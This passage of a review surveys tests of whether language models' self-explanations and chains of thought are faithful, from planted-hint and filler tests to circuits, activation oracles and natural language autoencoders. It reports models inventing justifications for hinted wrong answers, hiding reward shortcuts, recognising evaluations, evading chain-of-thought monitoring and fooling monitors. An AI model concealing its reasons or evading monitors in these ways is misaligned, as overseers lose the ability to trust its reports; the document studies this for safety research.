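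| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG calculated from these figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 0.34 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 0.33 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 0.23 |

The two best predictors also have the lowest NSG, so dividing by the room for improvement does not remove the difference between predictors. These two made predictions for only about a sixth as many cases as the others, which may have lowered their scores. The predictors agreed fairly well on how to rank the 18 models, so NSG is more dependable for comparing models than as an absolute measure. None of the five predictors was among the most capable models of its time, and a stronger one might benefit even less from the explanations.

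Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write open-ended explanations of their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour, and those claims were often wrong. An NSG averaged over weak and strong predictors could hide this difference.

Language models are also only substitutes for the intended reader if that reader is a person. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran the before-and-after test with both people and language models.

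### The choice of questions

Mayne and colleagues found that NSG fell as the second question moved further from the first. This is reasonable, since an explanation of one decision need not cover very different ones, but it lets an evaluator raise the score by choosing closer questions. NSG also depends on the kind of question. On a set of questions about social stereotypes, with changes generated by a language model, NSG was 0.09 for Qwen3-32B and 0.03 for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 0.35 for both in the main study.

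Evaluators can also select difficult questions. In the general part of their experiment, Hase and Potts kept only questions on which the predictor and the explained model disagreed about the correct answer, so the predictor had to use the chain of thought rather than rely on its own view. This gives an explanation more chance to be useful, but the result no longer applies to the average question.

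Karvonen and colleagues looked for surprising behaviour in responses to real users' prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers produced by a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When an investigating model renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30. The predictor had to judge whether a proposed edit would substantially change how often such behaviour occurred. Three tools for reading a model's activations gave the predictor no advantage over reading the conversation.

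A developer would most want an explanation when a model behaves surprisingly, and such behaviour is very different from the routine classifications in the seven datasets. The positive results for self-explanations on those datasets are therefore weak evidence that self-explanations would help with a case like the misread code.

### Longer answers and follow-up questions

Most of this evidence comes from questions with two possible answers. An observer cannot be expected to predict the exact wording of longer outputs. If a model explains that it puts people's names in its summaries, many different summaries would fit that explanation. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the observer infer a set of possible outputs and counts a prediction as correct if the model's actual output is in that set. The set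 has to be much smaller than the set of all possible outputs, or a vague explanation that excluded almost nothing would get a perfect score.

The tests also give the predictor one finished explanation. Chen and colleagues point out that people often ask an AI system several questions to learn how it behaves, but they left evaluating such dialogues to later work. In the self-driving-car example, the predictors could not ask GPT-5.2 whether it would still continue straight if the men and women changed places.

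## Tests of the reasons a language model gives for its own answers

Prediction tests measure how much a self-explanation helps a reader. Other tests look for specific failures. The evaluator changes something that affects the model's answer, then checks whether the model's stated reasons reflect the change. The causes of a neural network's answer are usually unknown, but here the evaluator knows at least one because they made the change.

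### Planted hints

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. Zaman and Srivastava, whose defence of the chain of thought came up at the start, run it in four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question. Suppose it chooses B.
2. The evaluator picks one of the other options at random, such as D, and asks again with a hint that D is correct.
3. If the model does not switch to D, the evaluator leaves the question out of the score.
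4. If the model switches, another language model reads the new chain of thought and judges whether it mentions the hint. If it does not, the chain counts as unfaithful.

The hint can be an opinion from a Stanford professor or an answer hidden in metadata. It can also be black squares that mark the correct option in some worked examples and the suggested option in the question itself. In other versions, the answer to every worked example is the same letter.

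Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) measured how often two models that write long chains of thought mention the hints they use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Some hints were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to a system and could decide whether to use the answer it found there. For these, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

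Brevity does not seem to explain the omissions, because the chains of thought that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it. This comparison is imperfect, since models also mentioned hints less often on harder questions, which may require longer reasoning. Further training on difficult mathematics and coding problems, where a chain of thought is more useful, at first raised the rate at which hints were mentioned, but the rate then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

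The judge in step 4 can be unreliable. Zaman and Srivastava's judge agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but it found only 31% of the chains that mentioned the hint, and only 36% of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint did so. Overall agreement can be high despite such errors when most chains don't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated their main comparisons on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and the conclusions held.

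The 25% figure also doesn't estimate how often models leave part of their reasoning out of a chain of thought in ordinary use. Following a hint takes almost no reasoning, so a model can do it without writing anything down. Anthropic acknowledges that its questions were too easy to require a chain of thought, and that on harder tasks a model might have to reveal its real reasoning.

### Omissions and invented reasons

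A chain of thought that leaves out a hint may still state considerations that affected the answer, like the hypothetical lender's letter that mentioned the missed payment but left out the income. It may instead give an argument that the model made up to fit the hinted answer. The hint test counts both as unfaithful, although only the second gives the reader a false reason.

Anthropic's other main experiment provides clearer evidence that models give false reasons. Researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often argued that the wrong answer was right. In one example, the model had to choose which of four things increases cancer risk, and the hint pointed to fish. The model argued for fish at length and never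 mentioned the hint. A reader would be misled about why the model chose that answer, and might also come to believe that fish increases cancer risk.

The test can also err in the other direction. A chain may mention the hint only at the end, to compare it with an answer already reached, and the evaluator will count this as an honest admission. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the hint test measures whether a model reports a known influence, which they consider useful, but not whether the text matches the computation behind the answer.

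### Inserted words and changed concepts

Pepa Atanasova and colleagues proposed a related test in 2023 for explanations written as ordinary text. The evaluator inserts words into the input and looks for insertions that change the model's answer. If the explanation does not reflect such an insertion, it counts as unfaithful. In the original version, the evaluator trains a separate network to find effective insertions for each model and dataset. A version that takes less computation inserts a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb.

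Suppose a language model screens loan applications. It approves an applicant whose file includes the phrase "missed a payment", but rejects her when the evaluator changes the phrase to "deliberately missed a payment". The model explains that the bank cannot rely on her to repay. The inserted word probably affected the decision by making her look unreliable, so the explanation reflects its influence. But a test that searches the explanation for "deliberately" would mark it as unfaithful. An explanation that copied out her whole file would always pass this test because it would contain every inserted word, but it wouldn't show which one mattered.

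Later versions of the test changed how the effect is measured and how the input is edited. Noah Siegel and colleagues (2024) measure how far the model's probabilities move, because an insertion can matter without changing the answer. Katie Matton and colleagues (2025) change a whole concept, such as a patient's age, instead of adding a stray word. Mayne and colleagues criticize all three designs. They argue that random insertions are often irrelevant or produce text unlike anything people write, and that changing one concept at a time cannot show whether an explanation covers factors that act together. With the first invented lender, an evaluator who changed only the income would learn that income mattered, but not that it mattered because of the missed payment.

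### Cutting, altering and unlearning the reasoning

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so an evaluator can alter it and see whether the answer changes. Four of the five tests below come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), and the fifth is from Martin Tutek and colleagues (2025).

| Test | What the evaluator changes | Result that counts as unfaithful |
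|---|---|---|
| Early answering | cuts off the text partway and asks for the answer | the answer stays the same |
| Adding mistakes | inserts an error and lets the model continue from there | the answer stays the same |
| Filler | replaces the whole text with dots | the answer stays the same |
| Paraphrasing | rewords the text and lets the model continue | the answer changes |
| Unlearning | trains the model to forget one step of the text | no step, once forgotten, changes the answer that the model gives without a chain of thought |

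Unlike in the usual tests, a changed answer after paraphrasing counts against faithfulness. A model that relies on the meaning of its text should give the same answer when the text is reworded. If the answer changes, the original wording may have carried information that an ordinary reader would miss.

The first three tests detect reasoning that came too late to affect the answer. Lanham and colleagues cut each chain of reasoning after every sentence and recorded when the answer stopped changing. They distinguished late reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. For example, a model's answer to "What is the capital of France?" may be fixed as "Paris" before it writes a word. If the model then correctly writes that it knows this as a fact, its explanation is true even though the text had no effect on the answer.

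*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models mostly gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought when they already leaned strongly towards one answer. Their reasoning was more likely to be unfaithful when they leaned only weakly. An evaluator who treats an unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithfulness may therefore pick out the wrong questions.

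The filler test can also make the reverse mistake and count unfaithful text as faithful. If the model in the cancer example writes its case for fish and then chooses fish because of what it wrote, deleting the text will change the answer, so the text will pass the test.

Unlearning avoids unnaturally altered text because it changes the model's weights and leaves the question intact. It tests whether the model relies on the knowledge in a step, even when the model doesn't write that step down. However, training a model to forget one statement may also damage related knowledge. The original rule also counts a whole chain as faithful if forgetting at least one step changes the answer, so a chain with one relevant fact and nine irrelevant ones would pass.

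### Chains of thought that fail one test and pass another

At the ACL conference in July 2026, Zaman and Srivastava presented a direct comparison of these tests. They collected chains of thought that had failed the hint test, using three small models, three sets of questions and three kinds of hint. In every combination of model, question set and hint, at least 80% of cases failed. They then applied the filler and unlearning tests to the failures.

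The filler test rated more than 20% of the failures as faithful in many settings, and 60% in one. For Llama 3.2 3B, the unlearning test rated at least half as faithful on every set of questions and with every hint. For Gemma 3 4B, more failures passed the filler test than the unlearning test. In a smaller comparison with two larger models, up to 72% of the failures passed the filler test when the hint consisted of black squares, but almost none did when the hint was in metadata, except for Qwen 3 32B on one set of questions.

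These figures are harder to interpret because the two tests count a chain of thought as faithful for nearly opposite reasons. The filler test counts a chain as faithful if the answer changes without it. The unlearning test applies only where the model gives the same answer without a chain, and it counts the chain as faithful if the model still relied on some of the knowledge stated in it.

Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's influence on p, the probability of the hinted answer, passes through the model's written reasoning. The old reasoning is what the model wrote without the hint, and the new reasoning is what it wrote with it. They used only new reasoning that did not mention the hint.

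direct effect = p(hinted question, old reasoning) − p(original question, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(original question, new reasoning) − p(original question, old reasoning)

Suppose a model initially gives the hinted answer a probability of 0.10. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises the probability to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Leaving the hint out but using the reasoning the model wrote with it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.50, an indirect effect of 0.40. The hint therefore affects the answer more through the written reasoning than directly.

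When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on every set of questions. The direct effect was generally larger for metadata, and the indirect effect was generally larger for black squares. With metadata, however, Qwen 3 32B's new reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

These results refute the claim that a chain of thought that omits a hint must be an after-the-fact rationalization with no effect on the answer. They do not show that the chain accurately reports the model's reasons. An invented argument for fish could have a large indirect effect without telling the reader that a hint had prompted it. The hint test checks whether the text names a particular influence, while the filler test and the indirect effect check whether the text influenced the answer. A chain can therefore fail the hint test and pass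 the other two without any error in measurement. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful.

### Reversed questions

All the tests so far require the evaluator to interfere. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning in responses to ordinary prompts. They asked models whether X is greater than Y and, separately, whether Y is greater than X. They used 4,834 such pairs and removed ambiguous ones, so a model that answered "yes" to both or "no" to both had contradicted itself.

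Researchers sampled several chains of thought for each question and looked for systematic patterns. Some models changed the facts they cited, or switched to a different line of argument, to support the answer they gave. For instance, a model might say that a river is 900 km long when asked whether it is longer than another river, but 800 km long when asked whether it is shorter, with each figure supporting a "yes". Each chain looks reasonable alone, but together they suggest that a tendency to answer "yes" led the model to give figures that fit, although neither chain mentions this tendency.

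A contradiction can also arise because a model recalls a different length for the same river each time, even if its text correctly reports the figure it used. Repeated sampling helps, since random errors should not consistently favour "yes". More seriously, the test detects only reasoning that leads to contradictions. If a model always chooses the more famous river and then gives lengths that fit that choice, its answers to the two questions will agree and it will pass.

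Arcuschin and colleagues also examined chains of thought on difficult mathematics problems. Some reached a correct answer through a clearly illogical step without acknowledging it, although the same model classified the step as illogical when asked about it separately. This method catches some faulty reasoning behind correct answers, but only where the fault is visible in the text.

### Testing the tests on edited models

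To find out which of these tests can distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, researchers need a model whose reasons they know. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to make such models by editing the facts stored in a language model. They edited one model to identify Rihanna as a researcher and another to identify her as a lawyer. Both answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful to the first model and unfaithful to the second.

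A good test should give the faithful explanation a higher score than the unfaithful one. Chan and colleagues measured this property, called diagnosticity, for feature attributions, using random numbers as the unfaithful explanation. The newer version improves on this by using a sensible sentence about the same subject as the faithful explanation.

The study covered fact-checking, analogies, counting objects and questions that need several facts. One counting question is how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. One edited model classifies the countertop as a fruit and the grape as furniture, so it still answers two. The table gives diagnosticity for two tasks and two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Guessing would score 0.50.

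| Test | Fact-checking, Qwen | Fact-checking, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Filler | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

CC-SHAP, the last test in the table, uses Shapley values to check whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same parts of the input. The filler test did well on fact-checking with Qwen, but with Gemma it usually gave the unfaithful explanation the better score. The paraphrasing test was the most consistent, but it was only slightly better than guessing, and the difference was statistically clear in only 5 of the 8 combinations of task and model. No test was clearly better than guessing on the questions that need several facts. Results did not consistently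 improve with model size across three Qwen models, the largest of which has 72 billion parameters.

The inserted-word test scored exactly zero throughout, but this makes the test look worse than it is. It gives each explanation only a pass or a fail, and a tie between the two explanations in a pair counts as a failure, as in the study by Chan and colleagues. The main experiments also used explanations written in advance to match the edits. These explanations could not mention a random word that the evaluator inserted later, so both explanations in a pair would usually get the same mark. Other pass-or-fail tests had the same problem. On fact-checking with Qwen, early answering scored 0.03 when it recorded only whether the answer changed, and 0.75 when it used the change in probability.

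The results depend on whether the edits worked. In the main experiments, the researchers edited a model by putting the new facts in its prompt. They then checked whether the faithful explanation was more predictable to the model than the unfaithful one. It was in nearly all fact-checking cases, but in fewer than half of the analogy cases, where the edits contradicted well-known facts. The scores for analogies therefore mean little. Even the fact-checking result is not conclusive, because a statement in the prompt makes similar text more predictable whether or not the model bases its answer on that statement. A low diagnosticity score could come from a poor test or from a model that did not reason as the researchers intended.

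More recent scores do not agree with one another either. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) used two of them to choose which self-explanations to include as examples in a prompt. The scores often disagreed substantially, and the choice of score could determine whether selecting "faithful" examples raised or lowered the model's accuracy. The effect on accuracy is only indirect evidence about the scores, since a faithful explanation need not be a helpful example. Also, when a model had answered a question wrongly, the researchers asked it to write a new explanation for the correct answer, so those explanations did not explain the model's original answer.

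### The vanishing signal problem

Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests and tests for faulty reasoning become less informative as models improve, which they call the vanishing signal problem. These tests depend on the model making a mistake, either by following a misleading hint or by contradicting itself. Better models make fewer such mistakes, so the tests have less to measure, even if the models' explanations are no more faithful.

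Suppose an evaluator gives misleading hints with 1,000 questions. An older model follows 200 of the hints and fails to mention 150 of those, while a newer model follows 4 and fails to mention 3. Both models omit 75% of the hints they follow, but the newer model's rate is based on only four questions and could easily be due to chance. If the evaluator instead reports omissions as a share of all questions, the rate falls from 15% to 0.3%. This drop comes only from the newer model's greater resistance to hints, but it could be mistaken for a large improvement in faithfulness.

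Anthropic acknowledged in its model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of faithful reasoning at the time. Mayne and colleagues quote this and propose Normalized Simulatability Gain as a remedy. This is the prediction score described earlier, and it does not depend on mistakes. It also gave a positive result in 2026 when the predictors read models' chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users.

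The problem is less severe for correct hints, because a strong model may still use one on a question it could not otherwise answer, and evaluators can keep looking for harder questions. The problem also does not apply where a model gains by taking a shortcut, since a more capable model may find more shortcuts.

Current models may also recognize an artificial test. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) describes an OpenAI study from November 2026 that measured how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. Depending on the model, they wrote this in 57 to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in 4.6 to 23.5% of the episodes examined from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. If this suspicion affects what a model writes about a planted hint, results from tests with planted hints may not apply to ordinary use.

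### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers who find undesirable reasoning in a chain of thought may want to train the model not to write it. For example, they might penalize a coding model whenever its chain of thought discusses a shortcut, such as writing code that recognizes the tests instead of solving the problem.

The penalty applies when the model honestly describes a shortcut it took. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without describing it. Anyone who monitored only the text would see the same improvement in both cases.

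Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a review of Google's reports on its model of that name, quotes the company's policy on the systems that monitor its models' reasoning. Under that policy, Google does not train directly against these systems or use their output as a training signal, so that the reasoning stays useful for monitoring. Rewarding a model for mentioning hints carries a different risk. Zaman and Srivastava warn that a model could learn to do well on the hint test without becoming more faithful about the real factors behind its decisions.

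### Faithfulness and monitorability

Monitorability is how well a model's text lets a reader notice problems. A chain of thought can leave out most of what influenced an action and still be monitorable if it contains a sentence such as "I will delete the log so that nobody sees this". It can also describe the model's reasons correctly but be hard to monitor, because the reader doesn't recognize the description as dangerous. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend monitoring chains of thought alongside other safety methods, but warn that the usefulness of this monitoring may be fragile and that decisions during development can reduce it. According to Mowshowitz, Gemini 4 Argon's chain of thought is readable by default, and the model can often defeat monitoring when it has a motive, though doing so worsens its performance on hard tasks.

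Reading a model's chain of thought does not always help a monitor catch violations. Exame reports a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of actions by another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. The published account includes neither an explanation nor the number of records. The chain of thought may have convincingly justified actions that would otherwise have looked suspicious. Related models may also share blind spots, a risk the institute points out. Other researchers, however, have found cases where a chain of thought exposed problems that the actions alone did not.

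## Checks against the model's internal computation

The tests described so far compare an explanation with a model's inputs or outputs. Researchers with internal access to the model can also examine its activations. Some look for the components that produce a behaviour, while others train a second language model to describe the activations.

### Circuits

A circuit is a small set of internal components that, according to the researchers who found it, produces a certain behaviour. They usually judge it by three criteria:

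- faithfulness: with every other component switched off, the circuit behaves like the whole model;
- completeness: the circuit includes every component that the model uses for the behaviour;
- minimality: the circuit includes nothing unnecessary.

This is behavioural faithfulness, so a circuit can score perfectly even if the researchers have misdescribed what its parts do.

Suppose a language model, asked for the capital of France, gives the word "Paris" a score of 10. Components A and B both retrieve the answer, and together or alone they add 6 points. Component C adds the other 4, whatever the question. A researcher can switch a component off by setting its output to zero or to its average over many other questions. A and B are inactive on nearly all other questions, so their averages are about zero, but C's average is 4.

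| Circuit | Score for "Paris" with the other components at zero | Score with the others at their average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 10 |
| A and B | 6 | 10 |
| A, B and C | 10 | 10 |

When researchers replace the parts outside a circuit with zeros, every circuit without C looks unfaithful, but when they use averages instead, A alone is perfectly faithful. Both results are correct, because zeros test which parts the output needs at all, while averages test which parts respond to this particular question. The reader therefore has to know which method they used, as with the filler for deleted pixels. Zeros can also put the rest of the network into a state that never occurs in normal use.

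To check completeness, a researcher can remove the same component from the circuit and from the whole model and compare the scores. If the circuit is A alone, removing A leaves a score of 4 (using averages), but the whole model without A still scores 10 because B compensates. The circuit is therefore faithful but incomplete. Adding B makes it complete, but removing either component then doesn't change the score, so each would count as unnecessary in a simple test of minimality. A better test is whether removing a component changes the score after others have been removed.

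### Explanations that fit equally well

A alone and B alone are equally faithful and equally small, so these scores are no basis for choosing between them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats such ties as the deepest problem in research on internal mechanisms. Large networks contain many redundant paths, and each may be enough to produce a behaviour, so incompatible explanations can fit that behaviour equally well. The paper cites Méloux and colleagues, who found many incompatible circuits in toy networks even after selecting for both faithfulness and minimality.

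*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain activity that predicted emotions. The paper runs a similar test on a version of BERT whose learned weights have been replaced by random ones, so the network has learned nothing about film reviews. For 300 sentences from such reviews, some of its activations still correlated with whether the review was positive or negative, and a simple classifier could partly predict this from the activations.

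A standard correction for the number of correlations tested removes the first of these findings. It is harder to rule out effects that look large compared with chance but are no larger than those the same analysis finds in a random network. The paper cites reports of such effects for circuits and several other methods, similar to the heat maps that failed the randomisation checks. A random network still computes something, so a circuit that reproduces its output is not necessarily false, but it is a mistake to label that circuit as, say, the part that detects a reviewer's opinion.

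The recommended remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised networks. If the trained network gives a stronger result than every one of 20 randomised versions, the probability of this happening by chance is at most 1 in 21, or just under 5%. This check can expose an explanation that would fit anything, but we cannot use it to choose between A and B.

More varied interventions can sometimes do that. A researcher can replace a component's activation with the one it has on a different question, as Anthropic did when it swapped Texas for California. If A alone determined the answer, giving it the activation from a question about Italy should change "Paris" to "Rome". But B would still support "Paris", so the model might not switch. If it doesn't, the explanation that names only A has predicted the wrong output. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which an explanation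 predicts the output correctly. Two incompatible explanations can both score high on this measure, and so can a false one if researchers use a very flexible method to match its steps to the network's activations.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes that researchers should report all the explanations that fit equally well instead of picking one. Someone who believes that a network implements one true algorithm can still agree, because they also need evidence that rules out the alternatives.

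### Activation oracles

Finding a circuit takes expert work, and so does reading one. An activation verbalizer is easier to use because it produces ordinary sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers that answer any question a user types about a set of activations. The procedure has four steps:

1. The explained model processes a prompt, and the researcher records its activations at one layer.
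2. The researcher writes a question for the oracle, with one placeholder for each recorded activation.
3. Early in the oracle's own computation, each recorded activation is added to the oracle's activation at the matching placeholder.
4. The oracle answers the question in words.

If h is the oracle's own activation and v is the recorded one, step 3 replaces h with

h + |h| · v / |v|

where |h| and |v| are the lengths of the two lists of numbers, treated as vectors. The rescaling keeps the added part within the range that the oracle can handle.

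The oracle is a copy of the explained model, trained further on about a million examples. In each example, it answers a question about the instructions the explained model was following, answers a yes-or-no question about a text, or gives the words just before or after the recorded activations. The researchers know each correct answer because it comes from the text.

The harder tests concern information that is missing from the text. In one, researchers had trained models to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The oracle had not been trained on activations from any model with a secret.

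### Natural language autoencoders

An activation oracle learns from questions with known answers, but such answers are hard to obtain for a model's unspoken reasoning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need them, because it scores a description by how closely the activation can be rebuilt from it. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The verbalizer describes one activation in a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from this text alone. The two train together, and the verbalizer receives a higher reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original.

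The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared distance from the original to the rebuilt activation) / (average squared distance from the original to the average activation)

A system that always guessed the average activation would score 0, and one that reconstructed every activation perfectly would score 1. If guessing the average gives a squared error of 10 and the reconstruction gives 3, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

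Training on reconstruction alone produced garbled text in some early runs, so the researchers first taught the verbalizer to imitate summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. This stage alone typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. For the summaries, the researchers asked Claude to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where a text breaks off. The summaries therefore read like reports of thoughts, which is partly why the finished verbalizer's descriptions do too.

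To test whether the descriptions are related to the model's behaviour, researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the verbalizer's text repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the text. They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended its line in "mouse" or "house". Some of the other completions were odd, such as a mouse "in a house of a cat".

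This is evidence that the text corresponds to something that can influence the output. It is weaker evidence that the original description was correct, because a strong push towards "mouse" might produce that word whatever the model had planned. A second experiment partly answers this objection, because it edited a word that never appeared in the answer. A system prompt told Opus 4.6 that it would be rewarded for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and changed the activation to match, the model gave more odd numbers than after a random change to the activation. However, the model's behaviour in this experiment was brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

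### False claims in the descriptions

The verbalizers also confabulate, making claims with no basis in what the explained model was processing. One description falsely stated that a text about Korean historical records mentioned a particular source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false claims were common and that longer training did not make them much rarer. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words were also more likely to be true.

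They then deleted individual claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. All these findings concern claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. An auditor most wants to verify claims about what the model was planning or suspected, and those can't be checked against any text.

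Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one kind of unverifiable claim, that Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated, by checking whether it appeared more or less often when it should. Descriptions containing this claim appeared in over 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 where the model never wrote that it suspected a test. They appeared in only 2 of 50 transcripts of real coding work, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate also tended to fall when the researchers rewrote the tests to look more realistic.

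The rewriting changed the text and presumably the model's belief, so a verbalizer that merely recognised test-like text would produce much the same pattern. The researchers got more persuasive evidence by directly strengthening or weakening the model's internal representation of being tested, which made the rate of such descriptions rise or fall accordingly. The results support comparisons between conditions, but a rate of 20% does not mean that the model held the belief 20% of the time.

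### Good reconstruction from false text

A description can score well on reconstruction even if its sentences are false, as long as it carries enough information to rebuild the activation. For example, the verbalizer might always write "the text mentions King Jungjong" when an activation represents Korean history in general. The reconstructor can learn what the phrase stands for and still rebuild the activation well. But a human reader would take the sentence literally and be wrong about most of the texts, which never mention the king.

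Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the verbalizer was probably not encoding information in its exact wording. But a false sentence about a king would still be about the same king in French, so the reconstructor could still use it.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests claims one at a time by changing each one and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets. It also identifies cases where the reconstruction depends on wording whose content is false. If the same wording doesn't help an evaluator that wasn't trained with the verbalizer, the paper calls it a private code between the verbalizer and the model that does the reconstruction.

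*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more drastic experiment, in which an autoencoder's training started from a verbalizer that made implausible claims. After training, this autoencoder explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for a standard one. A language model judged the claims against the conversation and general knowledge, and rated 0.7% of them plausible, compared with only 7.6% for the standard autoencoder. The reconstruction scores were therefore close, although the share of plausible claims differed about tenfold. Plausibility is not the same as faithfulness, but many of these claims were about the conversation itself, and implausible claims of that kind are usually false.

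Descriptions can even become less useful as reconstruction improves. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed 12 training runs on the small model Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. Scores on all their tests improved early in training. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's historical period and the techniques behind answers to mathematics problems, possibly because such details contribute little to reconstructing an activation, so the verbalizer learns to use its limited space for something else.

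### Answers from the input or from memory

Correct answers can mislead too. Suppose an oracle receives activations from a model processing text about the United States and, when asked to name the country's currency, answers "dollar". The explained model may have represented the dollar, but the oracle could also have inferred that the text was about the United States and supplied the currency from its own knowledge.

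Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this at the ICML conference with a simple control. They gave the original text and the question to an ordinary copy of the model, without any activations. The questions covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The table gives the average share of correct answers:

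| What answers the question | What it receives | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained verbalizer | activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Untrained verbalizer | activations | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary model | input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On Llama, the trained verbalizer, which had access to the activations, did no better on average than the model with only the text, and on Ministral it did worse. Earlier studies had used these questions as evidence for verbalizers, but the questions cannot show whether the verbalizers used or ignored what the explained model had added to its input.

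Li and colleagues then separated the two sources of knowledge. They trained the explained model on biographies of invented people, gave it a person's name, and asked the verbalizer for details such as the person's country and favourite food. When the facts matched what the name suggested, the trained verbalizer got the country right 72% of the time. This fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts among the names before training the explained model. The verbalizer's answers fitted the original facts better than the shuffled ones that the explained model had learned. When both the names and the answers were invented, the verbalizer got none right.

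In the reverse experiment, only the verbalizer had been taught the facts. It answered 12 to 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the topic. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers. But none of them were reports of the explained model's knowledge, because that model had never learned the facts.

Karvonen and colleagues obtained a better result with a similar set of invented people and a wider range of training tasks. Their oracles answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly for the open models they tested, compared with about 5% for an untrained verbalizer. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracles answered 35% correctly. The prompts contained only names, so some knowledge reached the oracles through the activations. The low scores may partly reflect how the explained models stored the facts. Those models could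 answer over 80% of open-ended questions about the people when asked directly, but did little better than chance when the same questions called for a yes or no.

The secret-word tests are further evidence that verbalizers can do more than reconstruct the input. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions named the secret word at 14 to 27% of positions, although the explained models had learned never to say it. A verbalizer that only restated the surrounding text would not have named the word, because the text did not contain it.

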